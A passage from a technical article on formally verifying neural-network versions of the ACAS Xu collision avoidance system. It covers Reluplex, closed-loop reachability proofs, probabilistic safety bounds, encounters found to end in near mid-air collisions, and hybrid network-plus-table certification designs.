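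The difficulty is the number of cases, because *n* units have 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, or 1,024 for ten units. Each of the small ACAS Xu networks that researchers set out to verify has six layers of 50 units, or 300 in total, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Many are impossible, as the table shows, but the program still has to rule them out.

### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first method that could handle networks of this size. (This is Guy Katz; the 2025 survey of collision avoidance is by Sydney Katz.) Earlier purpose-built tools had managed only about 10 to 20 units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming that starts with values that may break some of the constraints and repairs the violations one at a time. Reluplex also lets the ReLU rule be broken temporarily. It stores each unit's incoming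 total and output separately, and the two may violate the rule until the algorithm repairs them.

In the two-unit network, suppose the question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex works as follows:

1. It sets every number to zero. The output is now too low, so it raises the output to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two units, so it raises the first unit's output to 0.5.
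3. The first unit now outputs 0.5 although its incoming total is 0, which breaks the ReLU rule. It raises the incoming total to 0.5.
4. That total equals the network's input, so the input becomes 0.5. The second unit's incoming total becomes −0.5 and its output is 0, as the rule requires.

Every constraint now holds, so the answer is yes, with 0.5 as an example. Reluplex found it without splitting the problem into two cases, one with a unit on and one with it off. It splits a problem only after five failed repairs of the same unit, which is why the approach is known as lazy case splitting.

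Reluplex also tracks the range of values each unit can take, so that it can avoid unnecessary splits. If the input lies between 0 and 1, the first unit's total can never be negative and the second's can never be positive, so neither needs a split. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10 per cent of the units often settled all the others. If an earlier choice leads to a contradiction, Reluplex can undo several splits at once.

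Researchers compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems, with a limit of four hours per problem. Reluplex solved all eight, most in under ten seconds, and the best of the other solvers solved three.

These proofs could be wrong because Reluplex uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Exact arithmetic would avoid the rounding but is at least ten times slower. Reluplex regularly measures the accumulated error and corrects it when it grows too large, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

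### The ten properties

The researchers tested ten properties, each on one or more of the 45 networks. The times are totals for the networks on which the program finished.

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
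| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 3 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timeout | Not finished |
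| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | Proved for 1 | 28 hours |
| 10. Distant intruder, different network from property 6: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 6 hours |

The two properties failed for different reasons. For property 8, the program found an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the team planned to correct it by retraining. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but the researchers judged this behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so if that advisory was a turn, they may rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option even when the intruder is far away. Here the specification was wrong, and verification could show only that the networks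 violated it.

The time also depended heavily on the size of the region the program had to search. In a separate test, the researchers checked whether any small change to a single input point could alter the network's advice. For one point, they proved in 6 seconds that changes of up to 0.01 in each input value made no difference. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours on the same network. Property 7, which covers every distance, direction and speed in the network's range, was the only property for which Reluplex produced no answer.

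### Why some networks will always be hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues also argued that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A program can easily check a proposed violation by running the input through the network, but finding one can be as hard as solving a logic problem called 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*".

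A network can encode this puzzle. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not *c*" becomes 1 − *c*, and the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − (*a* + *b* + (1 − *c*)))

equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. This takes one ReLU. With *n* conditions, the sum of these values reaches *n* only if every condition holds, so asking whether the network can output *n* is the same as solving the puzzle.

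The inputs of a network can take any value between 0 and 1, so the proof also needs a way to force them to be exactly or nearly 0 or 1. The expression printed in the paper does not do this, because it also accepts 0.5. Requiring *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1) to be zero fixes this, because that expression is zero only when *x* is 0 or 1.

The result concerns the worst case over all networks, so it does not imply that any particular collision avoidance network is hard to verify. The 45 networks all have the same number of units, yet checking property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours on 41 of them and did not finish on the other four.

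### Searching for unsafe advisories

The ten properties describe sensible behaviour, but none of them came from a proof about how aircraft move, unlike the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved for the airliner version. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), with Jeannin as a co-author, combined the two lines of work in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*. They trained nine networks, one for each previous advisory, to imitate VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source policy based loosely on an early ACAS Xa prototype.

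The researchers wanted to find inputs for which a network's advisory was not safeable, meaning that no later change of advice could guarantee safety, although another advisory would have been safeable. Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, and the boundaries of these regions are partly parabolas that also depend on the ownship's climb rate. They made three changes:

- They divided the ownship's possible climb rates into 100 narrow ranges and used the worst case in each.
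- They replaced the curved boundaries with short straight lines, placed so that the region to search became slightly larger, never smaller.
- They cut each region into thin slices of tau, so that each slice had one straight line above it and one below.

They also had to assume that two aircraft might stay within 500 feet horizontally for ever, because the networks do not take closing speed as an input.

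Reluplex answered the resulting 42,032 questions in 11 hours on nine threads. It found 3,957 counterexamples, or 9.4 per cent of the questions. In about two thirds of the counterexamples, the network output "clear of conflict" when it should have advised a manoeuvre.

Reluplex returns at most one counterexample for each slice, whether the bad area fills the slice or only touches its edge, so the number of counterexamples does not measure how often the networks fail. In the main run the researchers found 456 counterexamples for the network whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict". In a separate experiment they found 1,476 for the same network, probably because they had cut the region into more slices.

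Some counterexamples revealed serious faults. In one, the aircraft were close in altitude and seconds from losing horizontal separation, and the network gave "clear of conflict" over a large area where a collision was imminent. The researchers suggested refining both the policy and the network, since a network may copy faults from its table as well as introduce new ones.

Many others arose because the requirement was too strict. In some places the region where a climb is unsafe meets the region where a descent is unsafe at a single point, and no other advisory is safeable there. A network would have to switch between climb and descent at exactly that point, which an approximation cannot do. The researchers proposed a weaker test, called safeable2, that leaves out places where only one advisory is safeable. These tests had assumed that pilots respond immediately, so the researchers also planned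 to include pilot delay.

Julian and colleagues proposed using the counterexamples to improve the networks but did not report any retrained networks, so their results do not show whether retraining removes the faults the method found. Because a network represents the whole table with one set of weights, correcting one area can change the advice in another, and engineers would have to repeat all 42,032 checks after each round of retraining.

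### From days to seconds

The ACAS Xu networks became a standard test for verification software. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) used 186 problems based on them. Properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks, and the other six properties apply to one network each. Reluplex had sometimes needed days for a single problem, but the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each.

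Most tools need much less time. In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, eight tools solved one typical problem in 1 to 28 seconds. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, six tools solved another in 1.4 to 18 seconds. If the organisers numbered the problems in the order of the properties, this second problem is probably an instance of property 1, on which Reluplex had spent hours per network. The slowest tools still take more than a minute on some problems, and one needed 114 seconds on a problem that another solved in 1.2 seconds.

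Given these results, the early run times are a poor guide to what is possible. The networks have had the same number of units since 2017, and the theoretical worst case has not changed either. The improvement came from better software and presumably faster computers. Progress on the much larger networks in the competition has been less even.

### What a property of one moment leaves out

Solving the whole benchmark would not show that the networks prevent collisions. A faulty network that always gave "clear of conflict" as its output, with a very low cost, would satisfy properties 1, 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10, all of which limit unnecessary turns. For example, it would meet the reasonable requirement not to alert for a distant, slow intruder, because it would never alert at all.

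Properties 3, 4, 5 and 9 require an alert only in tiny regions. Property 3 covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, nearly straight ahead, with both aircraft flying at close to their maximum speed. This region is about one part in 40 million of a network's input range. The aircraft are closing at more than 1,900 feet per second, so if they are at the same altitude, they will be within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.7 seconds. No turn at 3 degrees per second could prevent that, so although the proof for 42 networks shows that they alert in this situation, the alert comes too late to help.

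Even a property that covered every dangerous situation would still apply to each decision separately. Property 3 excludes "clear of conflict" but does not specify which way to turn, so a network that alternated between left and right turns every second would satisfy it while the aircraft flew almost straight on. The researchers also tested the networks on exact inputs, whereas ACAS X averages costs over several possible positions. As with interpolation in the airliner table, this averaging can produce an advisory that is not the best choice for any of those positions.

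Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, note that most research on the ACAS Xu networks had concentrated on properties of single decisions. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, argue that it is much more important that the aircraft never come within NMAC distance when the network controls the turns. Proving this requires a program to follow the network's decisions and the aircraft's motion together over the whole encounter.

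## Verifying whole encounters instead of single decisions, 2019 to 2023

In a whole encounter, each advisory changes how the ownship moves, and its new position goes back into the network to produce the next advisory. Checking this loop is called closed-loop verification. The usual method is reachability analysis, which follows a whole set of situations at once instead of one simulated encounter. A program starts with a set of geometries, works out every advisory the network could give anywhere in the set, moves the set forward by one second under each of those advisories, and repeats. If none of the resulting sets contains an NMAC, no encounter that starts in the first set can end in one.

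### Why the sets grow

A program cannot store sets of arbitrary shape, so it usually covers them with grid cells and rounds outwards. The resulting over-approximation contains every situation that can occur, but also some that cannot, and the program rounds again every second.

Suppose an aircraft somewhere between 1,000 and 1,100 feet climbs at exactly 45 feet per second. After one second it is between 1,045 and 1,145 feet. If the cells are 100 feet tall, this range overlaps two of them, so the program records 1,000 to 1,200 feet and starts the next step from that range.

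| Seconds | True range (ft) | Recorded with 100 ft cells | Recorded with 10 ft cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1,100 | 1,000 to 1,100 | 1,000 to 1,100 |
| 1 | 1,045 to 1,145 | 1,000 to 1,200 | 1,040 to 1,150 |
| 2 | 1,090 to 1,190 | 1,000 to 1,300 | 1,080 to 1,200 |
| 10 | 1,450 to 1,550 | 1,000 to 2,100 | 1,400 to 1,600 |

The advice adds a second error. Suppose another aircraft will pass at 1,050 feet in one second, and a collision means coming within 10 feet of it. The system tells the ownship to climb at 45 feet per second if it is at or above 1,050 feet, and otherwise to descend at the same rate. The ownship therefore ends up below 1,005 feet or at 1,095 feet or more, and no collision is possible. But the cell from 1,000 to 1,100 feet contains points with both advisories, and the program has to allow either one from anywhere in the cell. A climb gives 1,045 to 1,145 feet and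 a descent gives 955 to 1,055 feet. Both ranges include altitudes within 10 feet of the other aircraft, so the program reports a possible collision.

If reachability analysis finds no NMAC, the proof is sound, but an NMAC it finds may be a false alarm. Smaller cells reduce false alarms but require more computation.

### Proofs for simplified systems

Julian and Kochenderfer applied the method to VerticalCAS, the simplified vertical policy, and to HorizontalCAS, a similar open-source system that advises turns, inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu. For VerticalCAS they assumed an intruder in level flight and divided the possible geometries into 653,600 cells, with smaller cells where the aircraft are close in altitude. ReluVal, a verification tool that traces ranges of inputs through a network, found the possible advisories for every cell in 5.5 processor-hours.

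The analysis started with every geometry 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. When tau reached zero, the aircraft were at least 390 feet apart vertically. The set of reachable cells stopped changing 29 seconds later, so the proof holds however long the aircraft stay close horizontally.

The proof limited pilots to much gentler manoeuvres than the model used to build the table. Reachability analysis, like the safe-region proofs, ignores how unlikely a manoeuvre is. The table's model let an ownship without an advisory accelerate at up to a third of g, while the proof allowed less than a tenth. The two researchers then widened all the ownship's acceleration limits until the proof failed. With an extra 5 feet per second squared in each direction, the guaranteed separation at tau zero was 101 feet, barely enough to avoid an NMAC. With an extra 6, it was 12 feet.

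The proof also failed with a three-second pilot delay. If the network advised a descent while the pilot was still following an older instruction to climb, the ownship could pass above the intruder. The network would then reverse its advice, the pilot would again respond late, and this could continue until an NMAC. Adding an online cost that prevented a second reversal made the proof succeed again, at least with the tightest acceleration limits. The ACAS X designers had arrived at the same rule from simulations in 2013, when they made the penalty for repeated reversals infinite.

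HorizontalCAS took far more work to verify. Even with the speeds fixed at 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder, the analysis of its 40 networks needed 74.1 million cells and 227 processor-hours. It proved a separation of 1,046 feet if the ownship turned at exact rates and the intruder flew straight. When the turn rates were allowed to vary slightly, a near midair collision (NMAC) became reachable, so the researchers recomputed the table with a lower alert penalty and trained new networks. The new networks tolerated turn-rate errors of 0.2 degrees per second but alerted more often.

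Two other attempts failed. With equal speeds, the over-approximation included paths on which the intruder gradually approached and reached the ownship. With errors of up to 5 per cent in the intruder's position, the network queries took about a hundred times as long. Many cells also allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn whatever the previous advisory, so the program could not rule out endless reversals.

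### The prototype networks in continuous time

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, pointed out that Julian and Kochenderfer had checked the aircraft's positions only once a second, so an NMAC between two checks could go unnoticed. This hardly matters for the HorizontalCAS result, though it matters much more at airliner speeds. The HorizontalCAS aircraft close at 385 feet per second at most, so they could come only about 190 feet nearer between checks than they were at the checks themselves, and the proof had a margin of about 550 feet.

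Clavière and colleagues therefore bounded the motion over each whole second, using a numerical method that also bounds its own errors. They analysed the five ACAS Xu prototype networks for aircraft at the same altitude, which most earlier research had studied. The ownship flew at 700 feet per second, and the intruder flew straight at 600. Each advisory took effect a second after the measurement, and the ownship's sensors detected the intruder at 8,000 feet.

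The researchers divided the starting situations into 198,764 small boxes and split any box they could not prove safe, up to twice. To stop the number of sets from multiplying fivefold each second, they merged the closest ones whenever there were more than five. After about 12 days, they had proved 90.3 per cent of the starting situations safe. The share fell to about 75 per cent when the intruder approached from the left or right.

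The other 9.7 per cent remained undecided, but some of those encounters must be unsafe. In an exact head-on encounter, the aircraft meet about six seconds after detection. By then, a strong turn that starts a second late has moved the ownship only about 485 feet sideways, which is still an NMAC. No network could avoid it, because the assumed detection range is too short for the speeds.

### Networks that fail locally and still keep clear

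Irfan and colleagues first tested their 50 small-drone networks for local robustness. They counted a network as robust on a block of neighbouring table entries with the same advisory if it gave a single advisory throughout the block. They sampled about 1 per cent of these blocks for 45 of the networks. On average the networks were robust over 97.7 per cent of the volume, but one was robust over only 67 per cent.

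They then ran a reachability analysis with an ownship at 186 feet per second and an intruder at 142. The analysis was inconclusive with 6.86 million cells, but with 34.6 million it proved that no NMAC was reachable. This holds although none of the networks is fully robust, because a wrong advisory for one second need not lead to an NMAC if the system has time to correct it.

They analysed the original table in the same way. The figures below are the smallest horizontal separations, in feet, that the analysis could guarantee. A figure under 500 means the proof failed.

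| Turn-rate error allowed | Vertical separation lost during the encounter: table | Same: network | Same altitude from the start: table | Same: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 781 | 1,000 | 2,756 | 2,601 |
| 0.1° per second | 410 | 819 | 1,789 | 2,545 |
| 0.2° per second | 280 | 475 | 1,778 | 2,438 |

The network usually has a better guarantee than the table, and Irfan and colleagues conclude that compression does not seem to make the system less safe. But the guarantees reflect both the system's behaviour and the error of the analysis, which may be larger for the table, so they do not show that the network keeps aircraft further apart in practice. The proofs also cover only one pair of speeds.

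### A bound on the probability instead of a yes or no

A realistic pilot model almost always contains some unlikely sequence of manoeuvres that ends in an NMAC, so a yes-or-no analysis would call nearly every system unsafe. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, calculated an upper bound on the probability instead. (This is Sydney Katz.) Their method is a version of the probabilistic model checking that NASA researchers had used on the table:

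*P*(*c*) = max over *a* in *A*(*c*) of Σ *p*ᵢ × max over *c*′ in *C*ᵢ of *P*(*c*′)

Here *P*(*c*) is the bound for cell *c*, *A*(*c*) is the set of advisories that the network could give somewhere in the cell, and *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *i*, such as a pilot climbing harder than advised. *C*ᵢ is the set of cells that outcome *i* could lead to. The two maxima make the result an upper bound. For example, if an outcome with probability 0.5 could end in a cell with a bound of 0.02 or one with a bound of 0.10, the calculation uses 0.5 × 0.10.

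They tested it on VerticalCAS, this time with climbing and descending intruders. The assumed pilots followed advisories much less reliably than those in the earlier proofs. The ownship responded to the previous second's advisory, and each second it had a 20 per cent chance of accelerating in the wrong direction.

The first results were useless because the calculated bound for an intruder descending at 90 feet per second was 1.0, which no probability can exceed. The researchers then made the program split a cell whenever the cells it could lead to had very different bounds, which concentrates small cells where a collision is close. As they lowered the threshold for splitting, the bound fell to 0.372 and then to 0.0305. Splitting cells with conflicting advisories as well reduced it to 0.0268.

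On the full problem, the computation took about ten days on nine processor cores. The probability bound was 0.0605 from the worst starting state, in which both aircraft are descending steeply 40 seconds before they lose horizontal separation, and 0.0473 for two aircraft in level flight. Plain simulation from the same states gave somewhat lower probabilities with the same pattern.

The 6 per cent probability is not comparable with the 0.017 per cent from the US encounter model, because the first is an upper limit for the worst geometry with an unreliable pilot and the second is an average over ordinary close encounters. Using the method, the researchers also found a mistake in how they had generated the policy, which they thought they might otherwise have overlooked. Katz and colleagues note that the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits networks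 that take a few physical measurements and would not work for one that takes images.

### Starting from the collision

The results so far covered simplified systems, fixed speeds or a short detection range. Bak and Tran tried to verify the ACAS Xu prototype networks over their whole operating range. This meant ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200 feet per second and distances up to 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles). They changed the method in two ways.

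First, they rounded the network's inputs. In the first run they rounded relative positions to steps of 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and the ownship's heading to 1.5 degrees. The network can then receive only finitely many inputs, so a program can run it on each one and look at the answer, without reasoning about what happens inside it. The network's size and design affect only how long it takes to run, but the number of inputs still matters, as it did for the table.

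Second, they worked backwards from the set of NMACs. This set is much smaller than the set of encounters starting at ten nautical miles, most of which are harmless. The researchers divided it by the aircraft's relative position, both speeds, the ownship's heading, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft were level with each other throughout, which gave 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 pieces.

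For each piece, the program does the following:

1. It reverses one second of motion under the last advisory. For a fixed turn rate this is a linear calculation, so the program can reverse it exactly, without rounding outwards.
2. It lists the rounded states that this earlier set touches and runs the network on each of them. Because the choice of network depends on the advisory before that, it tries all five possibilities.
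3. It discards the states in which the network would have given some other advisory, since the encounter could not have happened that way.
4. It repeats this from what is left, until nothing remains or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. In the second case it has found a complete path from first detection to an NMAC.

In the earlier example with an aircraft passing at 1,050 feet, if the ownship ends up between 1,040 and 1,060 feet after a climb, it must have started between 995 and 1,015, where the rule advises a descent. If it ends up there after a descent, it must have started between 1,085 and 1,105, where the rule advises a climb. One step back rules out both possibilities, so the false alarm of the forward method does not arise. In theory, some paths could be traced back forever without reaching the starting distance, but the researchers never saw one.

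An unsafe path in the rounded system might be caused by the rounding. The program therefore reruns the encounter from the same starting point with the original networks and exact inputs. If there is no near mid-air collision, it halves the rounding steps one at a time and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either shows some rounded version to be safe or finds a real failure of the original system. A safety proof for the rounded version would not apply to the original, so an aircraft relying on that proof would have to use the rounding in flight.

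All the assumptions about behaviour favoured the networks. The intruder flew straight at a constant speed, the ownship obeyed every advisory immediately and exactly, and the sensors were perfect. The program checked for an NMAC only once a second.

### The encounters that failed

The first attempt usually found a collision in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. The original networks failed in the same encounters, four of which Bak and Tran describe.

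In the first, an ownship flying at 140 feet per second meets an intruder flying at 1,113. The network advises a right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, and 56 seconds later the aircraft are 309 feet apart. From the geometry, the fault appears to be the direction of the turn. Turning right swings the ownship round until it is flying in almost the same direction as the intruder, which catches up from behind. A steady weak left turn started at the same moment would have kept them about 2,700 feet apart. Bak and Tran instead suggest giving the system a longer range so that it can turn earlier.

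In the second encounter, which is worse, the intruder is overtaking at 1,100 feet per second and the ownship, flying at 114 feet per second, is already clear of its path. Had the ownship flown straight on, the intruder would have passed more than 4,000 feet away. Instead, when the aircraft are 54,540 feet apart, the network commands a right turn and repeats the command for most of the next minute, bringing the ownship within 254 feet of the intruder.

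The third shows that a fast ownship can fail too. The ownship flies at 964 feet per second, and the two aircraft start at different altitudes. When they reach the same altitude, they are 498.5 feet apart, 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit for an NMAC.

The last involves the most ordinary speeds, about 66 knots for the ownship and 231 for the intruder. The network advises left turns, then switches to a strong right turn a few seconds before the NMAC. The switch comes just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, where the intruder's bearing value jumps from −180 degrees to +180. Both values represent the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran think this probably caused the failure.

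Random simulation would have found some of these faults but not others. The researchers simulated 150 million encounters in which both aircraft started at the same altitude, drawn evenly from the whole operating range, and about one in 88,000 ended in an NMAC. All of these simulated failures had an intruder faster than 927 feet per second and an ownship slower than 453. The backward search found failures with an intruder at 390 feet per second and with an ownship at 882. Another 150 million simulated encounters, with the aircraft starting at different altitudes, produced only about seven failures.

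Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe only for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. This range begins at about 590 knots, faster than an airliner cruises, so the proof is of little use for drones. The proof is also weaker at these speeds because it checks for an NMAC only once per second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,200 feet per second each could cross the 1,000-foot width of the NMAC zone between checks, in less than half a second.

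With the same fixed speeds as in the HorizontalCAS proof, the backward method proved the larger prototype networks safe, with rounding, in 61 seconds on 128 processors. That is at most about two processor-hours, compared with 227 for the HorizontalCAS proof.

### What this says about ACAS Xu

Bak and Tran tested a research compression of an early prototype table. The standardised ACAS Xu uses tables, and its designers revised them many times after that prototype. It also applies online costs and averages over several possible positions, which the analysis left out. The four encounters are therefore not evidence that the approved system would fail. They also do not show whether the compression introduced the fault or the prototype table already had it, because the researchers did not run the same search on the table.

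By 2017 Reluplex had correctly proved 130 combinations of a property and a network, but those proofs did not rule out the collision in the overtaking encounter. Property 6 states that the network gives "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and Reluplex had proved it for the network that began the right turn that led to the collision. The intruder's distance, its bearing and both aircraft's speeds were within the property's limits. But the property covers only intruders flying in almost exactly the opposite direction to the ownship, within a range of headings about 0.3 degrees wide, and this intruder was flying in nearly the same direction as the ownship.

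Checking a wider property 6 might have caught that first turn, but it would not have caught the failure in the fourth encounter, which came from how one advisory followed another.

### Later work on the same networks

Most later work on the 45 networks returned to single decisions. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) measures how much of the input range violates a property, whereas an ordinary verifier stops at the first counterexample. It reports that property 2, which concerns a distant, slow intruder, fails on 34 of the 45 networks, one fewer than Reluplex reported. On one of these networks, at least 2.35 per cent of the inputs covered by the property violate it. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) puts upper and lower bounds on the probability of such a violation. It also uses property 2, which the original researchers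 had already judged a poor specification.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) returned to verifying whole encounters, this time for neural networks that give vertical advice. It uses the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved for ACAS X. The program only has to check that the theorem allows every advisory the network gives, so it avoids the growing sets that caused problems in the forward analyses. As with the table, an advisory can fail this check and still be harmless.

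## Proposals for certifying the neural version, 2021 to 2026

The neural copies of the ACAS Xu prototype use far less memory than the table, but they sometimes give different advice, and Bak and Tran found whole encounters in which the networks led to a near mid-air collision. Several groups have proposed using a network only where it provably matches the table and keeping the table's entries everywhere else. The proof then has to show that two programs agree, which is much easier to define than safe flight.

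### A network with part of the table behind it

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller with three parts. Neural networks give most of the advice. A "safety net" holds an extract of the table for the zones where the networks do not reliably copy it. Each second, a check module tests whether the current situation lies in one of those zones and, if so, takes the advice from the extract.

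To find the zones, the engineers divide the range of possible inputs into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table. For each box, a solver works out every advisory that the network could give inside it. The box passes if the table gives each of those advisories at one or more of the box's corners. In 87 per cent of the boxes the table gives the same advisory at every corner, so to pass, the network has to give that advisory throughout the box.

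A fast tool called DeepPoly checks the boxes first. It rounds outwards, as reachability analysis does, so it returns either "proved" or "unknown" for each box. Two exact solvers, Reluplex and a similar program called Planet, then work on the unknown boxes. For 304,000 boxes, DeepPoly took about 15 minutes and the exact solvers took 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network.

The boxes cover the whole input range, and every box without a proof goes into the safety net, including those on which the solver ran out of time. These undecided boxes make the net larger than necessary but leave no gaps in it. A gap could arise only from a false proof, which is possible in principle because of Reluplex's rounding errors.

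The figure of 304,000 boxes holds for one pair of speeds, 438 feet per second for the ownship and 414 for the intruder, with the aircraft already at the same altitude. Damour and colleagues justify these speeds by saying that they are usually the worst case and that slower aircraft get similar advice. But most of the failures that Bak and Tran found involved one very fast aircraft and one slow one, a combination this pair does not cover.

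*CertifAI* (2023), a set of slides from ANITI, an artificial intelligence institute in Toulouse, gives results for the full range of speeds, which takes 121 times as many boxes. It also shows how much the training method affects proof time.

| How the engineers trained the networks | 304,000 boxes, fixed speeds | 36.8 million boxes, all speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original networks from the Reluplex study | 84% proved in 5 days | More than a year |
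| Training on deliberately difficult inputs | 94% proved in 17 hours | 93.4% proved in 29 days |
| Training that limits how steeply the output can change | 92% proved in 26 minutes | 92.9% proved in 3 days |

### How much memory the design saves

Damour and colleagues start from a table of about 4 GB. Their 2021 paper puts the safety net at only about 4 kB. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best versions of the hybrid need 122 to 218 MB for the networks and 162 or 39 kB for the safety net, which makes them 18 to 33 times smaller than the table. The safety net is tiny by either paper's figures, but the 2026 figure for the networks looks too high. Forty-five networks with six hidden layers of 50 units need about 2.4 MB, and the Toulouse slides give 3 MB, so the networks alone may be about a thousand times smaller than the table.

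The safety net would then be the larger part. Storing the coordinates of a box's lowest and highest corners takes 24 bytes with fixed speeds and 40 bytes with all speeds. At 40 bytes each, the 2.4 million boxes that remained without a proof would fill about 97 MB. That is close to the 120 MB that the ACAS Xu designers thought would fit on existing computers, and it does not include the table's costs in those boxes. Engineers could store the list more compactly, for instance as one bit per box, but they would still have to keep the costs for about 7 per cent of the boxes.

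### Taking the table as the truth

Damour and colleagues argue for approval with an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to the reasoning and evidence behind it. It has about 120 elements. Its central step is that the authorities have already recognised the ACAS Xu tables through the industry standard, so a controller that reproduces the tables' decisions needs no separate proof that those decisions are good. The notation also lets the engineers record a "defeater", a reason why a conclusion might be false. They use one to ask whether agreement with the standard tables is enough, and answer it with simulations that compare the two systems in operation.

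This makes the argument short, but the hybrid inherits every fault in the table. Formal checks of the airliner version found cases where it gave an unsafe advisory although a safe one was available, and the standards committee changed that version's logic after publication. A hybrid built on the faulty entries would still have passed its proof. Each correction to the table would also require new training and another round of proofs, and the proofs take between three days and a month by the Toulouse figures.

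The agreement is also looser in the 13 per cent of boxes where the corners disagree, because the network may give any of the corners' advisories there. If the table advises a weak left turn at four corners and a strong left at the other four, a network that gives "weak left" throughout the box passes, although it contradicts the table at half of the corners. These boxes lie along the boundaries between advisories, where the order of successive decisions matters most.

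### Storing corrections one point at a time

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) took a simpler approach. In *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*, Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues (2024) worked with openCAS, an open-source imitation of ACAS X. They built a viewer that plots the networks' advice for any two input variables, so that engineers can look for irregular patterns. For the points where the networks fail, they stored the original table's answers in a sparse lookup table.

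DLR's published file format, the *SafetyNet Manifest*, comes with rules for a program that checks the files. Every allowed input must have at least one network or table responsible for it, and no input may have two networks or two tables. The table must also indicate whether it is responsible for a given input or the system should query the network.

The 2026 study by Christensen, Stefani and colleagues applied the method to HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. The researchers trained networks of many shapes, ran each one at every grid point, and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong. They trained and tested each network on the whole grid. Memorising the grid is the aim, because it contains every input the system will accept. In most machine learning, testing on the training data would be a serious mistake, because a network can memorise its examples and then fail on new ones.

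| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |

The researchers compare these totals with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS X, but that figure is for a much larger table in which speeds vary. A fairer comparison is with an array that stores the number of the best advisory in one byte for each grid point. This array would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, less than the hybrid in both cases. It would give the same advice as the safety net without needing a network.

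The problem for VerticalCAS is the size of each correction. A correction takes about 280 bytes, while an array needs one byte per point. The corrections alone are therefore smaller than the array only if the network is wrong at fewer than one point in 280, but it is wrong at about one in 45. The researchers estimate that a more compact format with 17 bytes per correction would bring VerticalCAS down to about 20 MiB, slightly smaller than the array.

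The study is more useful as a test of which networks copy a table well. The best ones had three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units. Larger networks gave less consistent results, and the plain ReLU function did better than two newer alternatives. Christensen and colleagues stress that these choices affect only the system's efficiency. Even the worst network gives a correct hybrid, because the table corrects the network's errors.

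They also warn that a version for the real standards would be considerably larger. HorizontalCAS fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers 0 to 600 knots. With similar spacing, a grid for the full ranges would have about 1.2 billion points for each combination of previous advisory and tau. If the networks were wrong at 0.35 per cent of those points, as in HorizontalCAS, and each correction took 21 bytes, the corrections would take up about 88 MB for one combination and 3.5 GB for 40.

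### Points between and around the grid

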